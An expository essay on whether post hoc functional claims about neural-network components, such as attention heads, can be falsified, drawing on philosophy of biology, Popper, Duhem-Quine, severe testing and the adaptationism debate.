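# Can post hoc functional explanations of neural network behaviour be falsified?

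## What it means to say that part of a network has a function

A functional explanation of a neural network is a claim that some part of the network, or something the network does, serves a purpose. Examples are the claims that a unit detects sarcasm or that a component keeps track of the subject of a sentence. Most such claims come from interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies how trained networks produce their outputs. Most are also post hoc, meaning that the researcher arrived at them after seeing the behaviour or internal pattern they explain. Whether evidence could show such a claim to be false depends on what the claim means, and saying that a part or behaviour is "for" something can mean several things at once.

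We can say what each valve in a water pump is for because an engineer decided that before making it, but neural networks have no such plan. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe them as grown rather than built. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that after training, the components take on specialised roles that programmers do not usually anticipate.

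### Networks and training

A neural network consists of simple units in layers. A unit takes the numbers x₁, x₂, … that arrive from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function σ, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero:

a = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The result a is the unit's activation. Activations vary with the input, while the weights are fixed after training. "This neuron fires on sarcasm" is a claim about activations.

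Most current language models also contain attention heads, small components that carry information from one position in a text to another. At each token (a word or piece of a word), a head assigns weights that add up to one across that token and those before it, and draws information from each in proportion to its weight. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", a head at "are" might put nine tenths of its attention on "keys". Researchers can display these patterns directly, which is one reason they so often describe heads in plain English.

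Training begins from random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones; for a language model, the loss is high when the model gave little probability to the word that in fact came next. Gradient descent then works out, for every weight w, how the loss L would change if that weight alone changed slightly, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

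w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size. The procedure repeats this step over many batches of data. It isn't guaranteed to reach the best possible weights, but *Growing Neural Networks* (2025) notes that it often finds good local minima, which are settings that no small change improves. Engineers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, during training. The random starting point is called the seed, and the same recipe run from different seeds produces different networks.

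A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, from a finished network's activations. A circuit is a subset of such a network's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a particular task.

### Three claims in one sentence

Someone who says "this attention head is for linking verbs to their subjects" may be making one or more of three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

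The match claim is that the head's activity follows the grammatical relation, meaning that at a verb, the head attends to the subject more reliably than it would if it followed a simpler rule, such as "attend to the nearest noun". A researcher can check this on sentences whose grammar is known. If the attention pattern does not show the relation, a probe may find it in the activations.

However, a match is a correlation, and the rest of the network may not use it. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, illustrate this problem using Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. A probe can classify a given square as black, white or empty from the model's activations. But suppose the activations held only a record of the moves so far. A probe that had learned the rules of the game during its own training could compute the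 board from that record, and would score well even if the network never represented the board.

A separate claim, about use, is that the head contributes to the network's output by means of the match. To test this, a researcher has to change something inside the network. In the Othello case, researchers altered the activations that the probe relied on, and the network's predicted moves changed as they should have if it had been tracking the board. The corresponding test for the attention head would redirect its attention from "keys" to "cabinet" and check whether the network now favours "is" over "are". Deleting the head would not be enough to confirm the grammatical description, because the head could follow subjects reliably but affect the output for some unrelated reason, and deleting it would still do damage.

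The last claim, the origin claim, is that the head exists because the match lowered the loss. This is a claim about the past. If someone happened by luck to type in the exact weights of a trained network, the copy would give the same results as the original under every probe and intervention, but the origin claim would be false of the copy. The use claim, as worded here, presupposes the match, while the origin claim presupposes that the match and the use both held at some time during training, though they need not hold now.

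### Two senses of function

Philosophers of biology have long separated the use claim from the origin claim. In Robert Cummins's classic 1975 account of causal-role function, a component's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the larger system, within an analysis of how the system exercises that capacity. The heart's function in this sense is to pump, because pumping is what it contributes to circulating the blood. The investigator chooses the capacity, so the sound of the heart also has a causal role for someone explaining how a doctor diagnoses a faulty valve by ear. In a language model, a head that passes on whether the subject is singular or plural has a causal role in the capacity to choose between "is" and "are", however it came to be there. Kästner and Crook describe interpretability research largely in these terms. They say researchers break a behaviour down into sub-functions,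 then assign each one to the part they suppose carries it out.

In the rival, backward-looking sense, a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there, as Larry Wright proposed in 1973. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander tied that explanation to a history of selection, which produced the selected-effects theory. *Functions and Populations* (Garson, 2024) illustrates the theory with zebra stripes, which on the leading hypothesis deter biting flies. If striped zebras left more offspring than stripeless ones for that reason, then deterring flies is the function of stripes, and stating that function gives part of a causal explanation of why zebras have them. The corresponding claim about a network, the origin claim, is that training produced or kept the head because attending from verbs to subjects lowered the loss.

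Defenders of the selected effects theory want it to explain some things better than a causal-role account does. One is the difference between functions and lucky accidents. *A generalized selected effects theory of function* (Garson, 2016) gives the example of a nose, which helps its owner breathe and also holds up a pair of glasses, though only helping with breathing is a function of the nose. Another is malfunction. A broken arm still has its function even though it can no longer perform it, because the function depends on the arm's history rather than its present condition.

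That second feature affects what counts against a functional explanation. Suppose the head fails to track the subject in long sentences. A researcher who meant only a causal role has to narrow the claim to short sentences, since that is where the head contributes. One who meant a selected effect can call the failures malfunctions and keep the claim unchanged. Unless the researcher says in advance which sense they mean, it is unclear whether the long sentences are a counterexample.

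Something can also have a function in one sense but not the other. Swampman, a philosophical thought experiment, is a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being created by a physical fluke. Cappelen and Dever (2024) observe in *Making AI Intelligible* that such a creature has no evolutionary history and hence no selected functions, though its heart would pump as well as anyone's.

A less fanciful case comes from *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which trained small networks on modular addition, where sums wrap round to zero on reaching a fixed number p, as on a clock face. The first stage of such a network, the embedding, is a table that gives each number its own vector of d entries. One experiment filled this table with random values, froze it, and trained only the later layers. With p = 59, performance on unseen sums improved sharply once d exceeded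 p. This is mathematically plausible because, with that many random dimensions, some linear projection almost surely places the numbers in a perfect circle, the arrangement that networks are known to use for this task. The frozen table has a causal role in the network's sums, because the later layers have nothing else to work from. But training never changed the table, so it cannot have selected the table for anything.

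### Does gradient descent select?

Outside such special cases, training does shape the components, and the question is whether it does so in a way that gives them selected-effect functions. The argument that it does is that every update takes its direction because of its effect on the loss, so what a weight does for the loss helps explain why it has its value. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that weight configurations that reduce error tend to persist, as fitter traits do, and that their function is their role in reducing the loss. They concede that mutations are random whereas gradient steps are directed, but think this makes no difference, because both processes supply a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal pursuit of it. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats the random initial weights as the source of variation and gradient descent as a strong and highly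 directed selective force acting on them. Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* uses a theory of this family to say what the word vectors of a language-processing algorithm represent.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) are sympathetic to the approach. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they accept that models go through something like learning, but find it less clear that models undergo the relevant kind of selection. Even if models don't, they suggest, learning alone may be enough to confer functions. They also worry about whether predicting the next word can give a model's states functions that involve the outside world, but this matters less for the attention head, since verbs and subjects are both in the text.

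The main objection is that selection requires a population. Zebras with and without stripes lived at the same time, and one sort left more offspring. A network in training has only one value for each weight at a time, and each update overwrites it, so there are no coexisting variants to select from. One reply is that a large random network contains all the variants at the start, and training picks out the useful ones. A commenter on *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* disputes this for complicated circuits. The commenter argues that the number of possible circuits grows so fast with their size that no network could be large enough to contain a dog-detecting neuron by chance, so training has to build one.

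Garson's generalised selected-effects theory removes part of the difficulty by dropping the requirement of reproduction. An item acquires a function if one of its activities caused it to be retained when other items were not. His central example comes from experiments on kittens in the 1960s. When researchers covered one eye from birth, most neurons in the visual cortex came to respond only to the other eye. When they covered both eyes, the neurons went on responding to both. Disuse alone therefore cannot explain the first result; the active synapses must have displaced the inactive ones. Although synapses do not reproduce, Garson holds that the retained ones acquire a new function, which is whatever activity caused them to be retained.

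Under Hebb's rule, a connection between two neurons grows stronger when one often activates the other. Garson holds that if this happens without competition, it amplifies existing functions but doesn't create new ones. An ordinary gradient step looks more like Hebb's rule than like the kitten example, since thousands of weights can grow in the same step without any growing at another's expense.

The limit excludes absurd cases. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but nobody thinks resisting erosion is the function of their hardness. In his later paper, Garson therefore defines a population as a collection of individuals of the same type that help or hinder one another's persistence by using shared resources. Rocks don't share resources in this sense, even when they grind against each other.

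Some networks come close to meeting the definition. In Ding and colleagues' modular addition experiments, now with a trainable embedding, the embedding table starts with faint circles at every possible frequency, and only three to five survive training. More survive when the embedding has more dimensions, which the researchers treat as the resource the circles share. The surviving circles also work in combination. The network cannot add with only one circle, its loss stays considerable with two, and the loss falls almost to zero with three.

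Yet the theory requires not only competition with a few winners but also that some activity of the winners caused them to win. The circles' contribution to the sums may well explain why circles of some sort remain, but it does not explain why one frequency remains and another disappears. That seems to depend a good deal on initial strength. The strength of a circle at the start correlated with its survival rate at 0.85, and when the researchers artificially enlarged one frequency well beyond the rest before training, it survived in nearly every run. These networks have two hidden layers of a hundred neurons each, and whether the attention heads of a large language model compete for anything in a comparable way is an open question. Garson offers the theory as an account of biological functions and makes no claim about artefacts.

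Millikan's work suggests a way to assign functions without appealing to a population. On her account, an item can derive a function from the mechanism that produced it, if that mechanism has the function of producing such items as means to some end. Roloff argues in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that every selected-effects theory needs such derived functions. Since engineers built the training procedure to lower the loss, its products might inherit functions from it without having competed with anything. But an attention head inherits the function of linking verbs to subjects only if it arose as a means of lowering the loss in that way, so this account still depends on the earlier claim about the head's origin.

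The other objection is about credit. An update changes all the weights together, so why should any one component receive a function from it? To a first approximation the arithmetic does divide the credit. Writing gᵢ for the gradient ∂L/∂wᵢ of each weight, a small step changes the loss by

ΔL ≈ −η (g₁² + g₂² + g₃² + …)

so each weight has its own share, and the shares of the weights in a head add up to a share for the head. Natural selection is cruder, since a zebra survives or dies with all its traits at once. Biologists themselves dispute which unit selection acts on: according to the gene's-eye view, which *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) describes as particularly reductionist, genes are the only relevant units. Shared credit does not by itself rule out selected functions in networks, then, any more than it does in zebras.

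Each gᵢ depends on the current values of the other weights, so a head's share at one moment reflects how the rest of the network was using its output at the time. The share also doesn't describe what the head does. It shows that changes to the head lowered the loss, but not whether they did so because the head linked verbs to subjects or because it attended to the first noun of the sentence, which in English is very often the subject.

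For testing, this gap matters more than the word "selection". Both sides agree that every update responds to the loss. The origin claim is the more specific one that training would not have produced or kept this head if linking verbs to subjects had not lowered the loss. Whether that claim is true does not depend on whether gradient descent counts as a selection process. For the term "selected-effect function" to be useful in experiments on networks, it has to mean this counterfactual dependence.

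### What "post hoc" adds

Researchers could make match, use and origin claims before they observe the network. A linguist might predict, before anyone trained it, that some head would link verbs to subjects. In practice, researchers normally observe first and make the claim afterwards. A language model with twelve layers of twelve heads has 144 heads, so comparing each head with forty grammatical relations takes 5,760 comparisons. The best match among so many will look impressive even if nothing in the network has anything to do with grammar. A researcher who then reports that a head "links verbs to subjects" would have reported a different head or relation with the same confidence if it had matched best.

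An observation that suggests a claim about function cannot also test it, because the claim was fitted to agree with that observation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi build falsifiability into their definition of mechanistic interpretability, and they contrast faithful explanations with "just-so stories" that give only an illusion of understanding. But an explanation can be post hoc without being a just-so story. Every hypothesis about zebra stripes is post hoc, since people saw the stripes before they tried to explain them. The hypothesis that the stripes deter flies gained support from a different observation, that tsetse flies avoid landing on striped surfaces, which could have turned out to be false.

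## What would refute a functional explanation

The fly hypothesis about zebra stripes could have failed its test on tsetse flies, so it meets Karl Popper's criterion for a scientific statement. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, published in German in 1934, Popper proposed that a statement is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it.

The claim "this head tracks the subject" does not specify which observation would refute it. Researchers cannot observe tracking directly, so they have to derive from the claim a result that an experiment could fail to produce, and the derivation needs further assumptions.

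### What a failed prediction refutes

The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that these further assumptions weaken any refutation, and the philosopher W. V. Quine later extended the point to knowledge in general. Let H be the hypothesis, A₁ to Aₙ the auxiliary assumptions, and O the predicted observation:

(H and A₁ and … and Aₙ) implies O

If O does not occur, it follows that at least one of H, A₁, …, Aₙ is false. Logic does not settle which.

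Suppose a researcher predicts that removing the subject-tracking head will make a network choose wrong verb forms. The prediction relies on at least four auxiliary assumptions:

- The input set contains sentences in which the verb form depends on finding the subject. "The key is on the table" has only one noun before the verb, so any rule that finds a noun will do.
- The ablation method removes the head's contribution and does no other damage. Setting the head's output to zero may give later layers a value they never met in training, while substituting its average output is a different experiment and can give a different result.
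- The metric registers the effect. If the probability of the right verb falls from 0.95 to 0.6, accuracy does not change at all.
- The head is the right component to remove. If another head carries the same information, removing one of them changes little.

The last assumption mattered in a real case. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes how researchers found a single neuron in a text-predicting network whose activity followed the sentiment of the text. Donnelly and Roegiest later ablated this "sentiment neuron" and found that the network could detect and label sentiment almost as well as before. Their result refutes the claim that the network needs the neuron for this, but not the finding that the neuron's activity follows sentiment. Someone who still thinks the network uses the neuron can reply that other neurons carry the same information.

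Some auxiliary assumptions come with the method. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as combinations of a few "features" drawn from a large dictionary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses one is committed to the theory that features are sparsely active and correspond to directions in activation space. If the autoencoder finds no feature for grammatical subjects, the network may not represent them, or it may represent them in a form the method cannot find.

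Refutation is still possible, because researchers can test many auxiliary assumptions separately. They can try the ablation method on a component whose effect they already know, or check for a second head that could take over before they remove the first. If the main prediction then fails, they can't easily blame an assumption that has already passed its own test.

### When a passed test counts

A passed test can also mislead. Popper held that only severe tests lend a claim support, and the philosopher Deborah Mayo has since built an account of statistical evidence on the idea. A test is severe if the claim would probably have failed it were the claim false. Mayo does not assign probabilities to hypotheses, but for readers who do, Bayes' theorem gives a similar lesson:

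odds after passing = odds before × P(pass if true) / P(pass if false)

Suppose a head that tracks the subject passes a certain test with probability 0.95. If the subject is always the first noun in the test sentences, a head that merely attends to the first noun also passes with probability 0.95. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so a pass doesn't help the researcher tell which kind of head it is. A different test could use sentences like "In the drawer the keys to the cabinet are", where the subject is neither the first noun nor the one nearest the verb. If the first-noun head passes this test with probability 0.05 and the subject-tracking head still passes with probability 0.95, a pass multiplies by 19 the odds that the head tracks the subject rather than the first noun.

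Research on saliency maps shows how a whole line of work can proceed without severe tests. These maps are heatmaps over an input, often an image, meant to show which parts mattered to the network's decision, such as a cat's ears when the network answers "cat". Leavitt and Morcos report that Adebayo and colleagues found that many saliency methods gave nearly the same maps after the network's weights had been replaced with random ones, and that the maps often resembled the output of a simple edge detector. People find edges meaningful, so the maps would have looked sensible whatever the network had learned.

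### The case against intuition

Leavitt and Morcos use two case studies, saliency maps and research on single neurons, to argue that interpretability relies too much on intuition. They think the field too often assumes that a method reflects something real about the network and that the examples shown are typical.

Their opening example is the bell curve, which shows how intuitions from one or two dimensions give the wrong answer in higher dimensions. Most of the curve's mass is near the centre, but in hundreds of dimensions, as with network activations, nearly all the mass of the same distribution lies in a thin shell some way from the centre.

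Images generated to show what a neuron responds to most can mislead in the same way. In an example from Huszár, a neuron responds to random static, but a method that computes its ideal input may return a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that excite it most. One study found that saliency maps did not help people predict a network's answers, and another found that they helped only weakly.

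They regard intuition as the source of hypotheses and do not want researchers to give it up. They mainly recommend turning it into specific predictions, preferably numerical ones. They show how by improving, step by step, a hypothesis about feature-selective neurons, which respond more to one kind of input than to others.

| Grade | Hypothesis | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of the network's function | Nothing definite, since "foundation" is too vague |
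| Weak | If selectivity matters, the network will contain selective neurons | Finding none |
| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, removing selective neurons will lower accuracy | No loss of accuracy |
| Strong | Removing neurons selective for curves, say, will lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to each neuron's selectivity; if the network relies more on directions that span many neurons, removing such a direction will do more damage | Damage unrelated to selectivity; for the rival, damage no greater than from removing single neurons |

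The weak hypothesis is falsifiable, but a test of it is not severe. A large network is likely to contain some neurons that look selective for something, whether or not selectivity matters, and the hypothesis includes no baseline for how many to expect. The strong hypothesis predicts where the damage should occur and how large it should be, and it is paired with a rival that predicts a different result.

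Even so, the experiments in the strong version cannot establish everything claimed for them. Leavitt and Morcos say this version separates necessity from sufficiency, but earlier in the paper they say that ablating single neurons cannot show whether selectivity is sufficient for good performance or whether the network had to learn it. Ablation shows only what happens when a neuron is removed from a network that was trained with it. To address the other questions, they trained networks with a penalty on selectivity.

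Chris Olah and colleagues had addressed this sort of worry earlier in 2020 in *Zoom In*. They argued that claims about circuits are falsifiable, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change if they edit its weights. They also said that for small enough circuits, such questions become a matter of mathematics. Leavitt and Morcos were evidently not satisfied, since they list *Zoom In* among work whose claims rest only on visualisation or qualitative properties.

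Whether editing a weight tests a functional claim depends on what the researcher predicts. *Zoom In* describes a circuit that detects cars by combining units for parts such as windows and wheels. Setting the weight from a "wheel" unit to zero lowers the car unit's total input by that weight times the wheel unit's activation. Correctly predicting this drop confirms only the arithmetic, because the prediction would hold even if the "wheel" unit responded to dinner plates. The prediction tests the label only if it is about pictures, for instance that the edit will weaken the response to cars with visible wheels but not to other cars.

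### Grading methods and defining the field

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) call a claim falsifiable if targeted tests or interventions could in principle prove it wrong. In their view, methods that intervene on the network meet this standard better than heatmaps and visualisations do, but the hypotheses they produce are still only weakly to moderately falsifiable.

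They find three faults in current causal work. Intervening on a feature often affects several behaviours at once, the same intervention doesn't reliably have the same effect on similar inputs, and several different features can appear to control the same behaviour. In one of their examples, researchers used a sparse autoencoder on chat-formatted text to find a feature for refusing requests, but the feature failed to carry over to ordinary web text.

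The diagnosis confuses being refuted with being unfalsifiable. If a researcher claimed that a feature controls refusal in all text, the failure on web text refuted that claim, so it was falsifiable. Inconsistent effects make a claim unfalsifiable only when nobody has said how consistent they must be. Lee and colleagues come close to saying this when they ask for "clear criteria for success or failure".

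They end with a table that grades whole families of methods. Concept bottleneck models, which make decisions using concepts that experts have labelled, count as falsifiable. Sparse autoencoders and probes get a "maybe", and attention gets a "no". But only the claims made using a method can be true or false, not the method itself. For example, a few hundred sentences could refute the claim that "before a verb, this head attends to the subject more than to any other noun". The low grade makes more sense for the further claim that where a head attends explains why the network gave its answer.

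Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and make falsifiability part of their definition of mechanistic interpretability. The definition also requires an explanation to be about the network itself rather than the software around it, to refer to real entities, and to trace a causal chain without gaps. They explain these three other conditions by contrast with explanations that don't meet them, but they don't do this for falsifiability.

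The condition about causal chains matters more for functional explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast causal explanations with "telic" ones, which appeal to a purpose. By that standard, "this head is for linking verbs to subjects" becomes a mechanistic explanation only when someone says how the head finds the subject, what it passes on, and which later parts use it.

Their notion of explanatory faithfulness suggests what would refute an explanation. The explanation has to match the network's activations closely at every layer as well as in the final output, so an account that gets the verbs right but the intermediate steps wrong is unfaithful. They say that how precise the match must be, and even how to measure precision, depends on what the interpreter wants the explanation for. That may well be true, but it means a researcher has to choose a threshold before a mismatch can refute anything.

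Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that if a badly wrong explanation predicted the activations at each layer, its success would be a near-miracle. This is the reasoning behind severe testing, and it supports an explanation only if a wrong one would probably have failed the test. They concede in a footnote that the significance levels researchers use may be much too weak to support their conclusion.

### Is being post hoc a fault?

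Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. Einstein's theory of gravity accounted for the difference in 1915, and physicists took this as strong support even though the observation was decades old. The theory had no free parameter that Einstein could have adjusted to fit the observation. A known result can therefore support a later hypothesis, but the support is weaker if someone shaped the hypothesis to fit the result, which is called accommodation.

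A researcher who describes a head after inspecting it can adjust the choice of head, the grammatical relation, the sentences, and what counts as a match. If chance alone produces a certain score once in a thousand comparisons, about six of the 5,760 pairs of heads and grammatical relations in the earlier example will reach it even if no head has anything to do with grammar. If the researcher then tests those six on new sentences by the same standard, the chance that any of them passes again is about 0.6%.

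Testing an explanation on new sentences helps guard against a lucky match, but not against a confound that the new sentences share with the old ones. If the subject is the first noun in both sets, a head that tracks the first noun will pass both tests of the claim that it tracks the subject.

Fitting an explanation to known results is worse when the reader cannot tell that it happened. The psychologist Norbert Kerr coined the term HARKing in 1998 for hypothesising after the results are known and presenting the hypothesis as if it had come first. Leavitt and Morcos warn about the related problem of "researcher degrees of freedom", the many small decisions about what to include, compare and measure that can push a result towards the answer the researcher hopes for. They note that someone who judges visualisations by eye may pick favourable examples without meaning to.

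The usual remedy is to write down the prediction and the threshold for success before the analysis. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, tries this on a language model of about 104,000 parameters. The model takes sequences of three kinds of bracket and outputs each bracket's type, the depth of nesting, and whether the sequence is still valid. McCann set four thresholds for a full specification of how the model works, and later applied them to four more networks trained from other seeds. Outputs were compared using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

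| Comparison | Threshold | Original network | Four other seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities (KL divergence) | below 0.0001 | 0.000174, failed | three passed, one failed at 0.00019 |
| Weights (largest mean squared difference) | below 0.001 | 0, passed trivially | 0.26 to 0.30, all failed |
| Predicted and measured patching effects (correlation) | above 0.99 | 0.9996, passed trivially | 0.52 to 0.69, all failed |
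| Predicted and measured ablation effects (correlation) | above 0.99 | 0.9997, passed trivially | the same measurement as patching |

The thresholds were useful in that a correlation of 0.69, which many papers would call substantial, had to go down as a failure. McCann is also open about the passes that mean nothing. The specification was the trained network itself with labels attached, so comparing its weights with the network's was bound to give zero. The predicted effects came from integrated gradients, a method that adds up the gradient along a straight line from a component's average activation x̄ to its actual activation x:

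f(x) − f(x̄) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(x̄ + t(x − x̄)) · (x − x̄) dt

The left side is the effect of the ablation and the right side is the prediction. They are equal by the fundamental theorem of calculus, whatever the component does.

The original plan used a different predictor, which multiplied the gradient at x by the change in activation. Its correlations with the measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59 across five seeds. McCann blamed the predictor rather than the specification, arguing that gradients near the end of training are too small and noisy to support such an extrapolation. The predictor did just as badly on Pythia-70m, a separate language model, which makes the diagnosis credible. Still, after the predictor was replaced, the specification could no longer fail the test.

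Other parts of the plan also changed. McCann switched regularisers because the planned penalty would have kept the network from ever reaching the output threshold, and calls this the project's "one deviation". But McCann also reports using the new predictor, deriving the specification from the network instead of writing it by hand, and using a tenth of the planned samples. Fixing a threshold in advance offers less protection if the test itself can change.

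To explain the failures on other seeds, McCann proposed that the networks do the same computation in internal coordinates that differ by a rotation. McCann then tested this post hoc hypothesis on nine Pythia models. After a fitted rotation, a sparse autoencoder trained on one model explained 85 to 99% of the variance in another's activations. Without the rotation, it did worse than guessing the average in most layers. But the test may not be very severe, because in the bracket networks, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations scored 94 to 98%, close to the 98 to 99% for rotated activations.

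The most serious gap for functional explanations is that none of the four thresholds tests the labels. McCann calls one head a depth counter and another a family matcher, but swapping the names would not change any number in the table.

### Three statements from one vague claim

To put a label at risk, the prediction has to depend on it. Suppose a researcher has looked at a head on ordinary sentences and concluded that it is "for tracking the subject". A language model predicts each word from the position before it, so if the head is to influence the verb, it has to find the subject at the word just before. The researcher could commit to three statements before looking at any new data:

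1. In 500 new sentences built like "In the drawer the keys to the cabinet are", the head will attend to the subject more than to either of the other nouns at least 90% of the time. A head that follows the first or the nearest noun would score close to zero, and one that picks among the three at random would score about a third.
2. Moving the head's attention from "keys" to "cabinet" will at least halve the odds of "are" against "is". If the sentence has "cabinets" instead, the same change will move the odds by less than a tenth. No shift in the first case would mean that the head's attention makes no difference to the verb. An equal shift in both would mean that the disturbance matters and the number of the noun does not.
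3. If the researcher trains ten small networks on text in which singular and plural verbs look the same, at most one will develop a head that meets the first statement, while at least eight of ten trained on normal text will. If such heads turn up equally often in both groups, the need to make verbs agree does not explain why they exist.

The last statement is about heads of a certain kind because it is unclear what it would mean for a differently trained network to contain this very head. It also has to mention agreement, since finding the subject could lower the loss in other ways, for example by helping the network predict that "jam" is a more likely verb than "sing" when the subject is "keys". A researcher who cannot train twenty networks can leave the statement out, but should then make no claim about why the head is there.

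The exact numbers are a matter of judgement, and someone else might accept 80%. But if the head scores 70% on the first test, the statement is false. The researcher may then narrow the claim to short sentences, but that is a new post hoc claim and needs testing on new sentences.

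## How to recognise an adaptive story that cannot be refuted

Narrowing a failed claim and testing it again is ordinary science, but a researcher who does this after every failure will never conclude that an attention head has no function. Biologists have argued about this habit since 1979, when the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin accused their colleagues of explaining animals' traits with stories that no result could overturn.

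### Spandrels

The central dome of St Mark's in Venice rests on rounded arches, and where two arches meet at right angles they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. Each of the four spandrels holds a mosaic of an evangelist, with a man pouring water from a pitcher in the narrow part below. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, explain that a dome on rounded arches has to have spandrels, and the artists made use of them. The pictures fit so well that a visitor might mistakenly think the spandrels exist to hold them.

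A spandrel is therefore a byproduct of making something else. Spandrels can have a causal-role function, such as displaying evangelists, but this isn't why they exist. "Panglossian" refers to Dr Pangloss in Voltaire's *Candide*, who thinks noses exist to carry spectacles.

Gould and Lewontin criticise biologists they call adaptationists, who divide an organism into traits and explain separately what natural selection made each one for. Gould and Lewontin do not deny that selection happens, and say they would object much less if some explicit test could lead biologists to give up an adaptive explanation in a particular case. But they find that biologists replace one adaptive explanation with another. For example, anthropologists first explained the shape of Inuit faces as an adaptation to cold, and later as an adaptation to heavy chewing. When biologists have no replacement, they assume that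 one exists. Costa and Bisol looked for a link between genetic variation in deep-sea animals and the stability of their environment, found none, and suggested that different groups of animals have different "adaptive strategies".

Biologists can also blame their own ignorance of how the organism lives. Alfred Russel Wallace argued in 1899 that every detail of a land snail's colour and form could be adaptive, because differences in sun or wind too slight for people to notice might matter greatly to the snail. Finally, biologists can assume that a trait evolved for its present use. A museum label suggested that *Tyrannosaurus* used its tiny front legs to get up from lying down. Perhaps it did, but its ancestors had longer front legs, which may have shrunk as a side effect of growth in the head and hind legs. Biologists can test this side-effect explanation by studying how body parts scale with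 one another.

The fullest example is David Barash's study of mountain bluebirds. He placed a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs while the real male was away, once before the female laid eggs and twice afterwards. Before laying, the returning male attacked the dummy and, less often, his mate. By the last test he attacked the dummy less and his mate hardly at all. Barash reasoned that a male has most to lose from a rival before the eggs are laid. Gould and Lewontin point out that the male might simply have recognised the dummy, and that Barash could have checked this by showing it to other males for the first time after laying.

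Morton and colleagues then repeated the experiment on eastern bluebirds, whose males did not attack their mates at any stage. They suggested that replacement females might be scarcer in this species, so that a male who drove his mate away would struggle to replace her, and concluded that both studies were consistent with evolutionary theory. Gould and Lewontin ask "what good is a theory that cannot fail in careful study". However, the suggestion about scarce females could fail if a count of both species showed that unmated females were no scarcer among eastern bluebirds, and it is empty only if biologists accept it without such a count.

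Individual adaptive stories sometimes fail. The philosopher Herbert Spencer told Francis Galton that fingerprint ridges protect sweat glands that open between them. Galton replied that the glands open along the tops of the ridges. Gould and Lewontin object when such a failure leads only to a search for another purpose.

### In defence of asking what a trait is for

Mayr (1983), in *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?*, answers that trying another hypothesis when one fails is standard practice in every science. Researchers who wanted to know how birds navigate tested the sun, the stars, magnetism and smell in turn, and nobody accused them of storytelling. Asking about function has also led to discoveries, as when asking why veins have valves helped William Harvey discover the circulation of the blood. Mayr thinks most adaptive hypotheses are falsifiable, and gives the example of beak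 differences between Galápagos finch species, which biologists can compare with the seeds the birds eat and the competitors they face.

However, Mayr also says that a biologist may attribute a trait to chance only after all attempts to explain it by selection have failed, and nobody can exhaust those attempts. His comparison with bird navigation is also incomplete, because a bird that finds its way home must be using some cue, whereas a trait need not have any function.

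The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended adaptationism in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) as a kind of reverse engineering. Someone taking apart an unfamiliar machine makes little progress without assuming that most of its parts do something. Dennett also disputed the cathedral example, arguing that builders had other ways to fill the corners under a dome and chose these surfaces partly because they suited mosaics. If he is right, biology's best-known example of a byproduct had a function. Calling something a byproduct therefore also requires evidence, in this case about what else the builders could have done.

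Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, wanted to settle the general dispute by experiment. An optimality model predicts what value a trait would have if selection were the only influence on it. If the model predicts that a bird should lay four eggs and the birds lay six, selection, as the model represents it, does not explain the number of eggs. If such models predicted most traits accurately, they would support adaptationism as a general claim about nature.

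In *Testing Adaptationism*, Brandon and Rausher (2017) object that both the hypothesis and the test are seriously flawed. Testing a claim about "most traits" requires a fair sample of traits, and there is no agreed list to draw one from. A modeller can also repair a failed model by adding a trade-off or a constraint. According to Potochnik's *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*, biologists seldom use these models to claim that selection was the only important influence, and often use them just to represent the part selection played. Still, the method derives a numerical prediction from a purpose, and a measurement can contradict that prediction.

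In *Adaptationism and the Logic of Research Questions*, Lloyd (2015) examines the question biologists start from. "What is the function of this trait?" allows the answers "its function is F" and "its function is G", but not "it has none". A biologist who asks "Does this trait have a function?" or "What accounts for this trait?" can also answer that the trait is a byproduct, or that the species inherited it from an ancestor.

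Lloyd argues that researchers who ask the narrower question overlook some evidence. Her main example is the female orgasm. Donald Symons proposed in 1979 that it is a byproduct of selection on male orgasm, since male and female embryos start with the same tissues. Men have nipples for a similar reason. As evidence for this account, Lloyd cites the anatomy the sexes share and 35 studies of 141,229 women. Yet some adaptationists held that the only way to show that a trait is a byproduct is to look for signs of design and find none. They treated the byproduct account as what remains when all other explanations fail, although it makes its own predictions.

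The same is true of a byproduct account of an attention head. Suppose a head attends to subjects only because it favours words near the start of a text. It should then also favour early words in a shopping list, which has no verbs and so no subjects.

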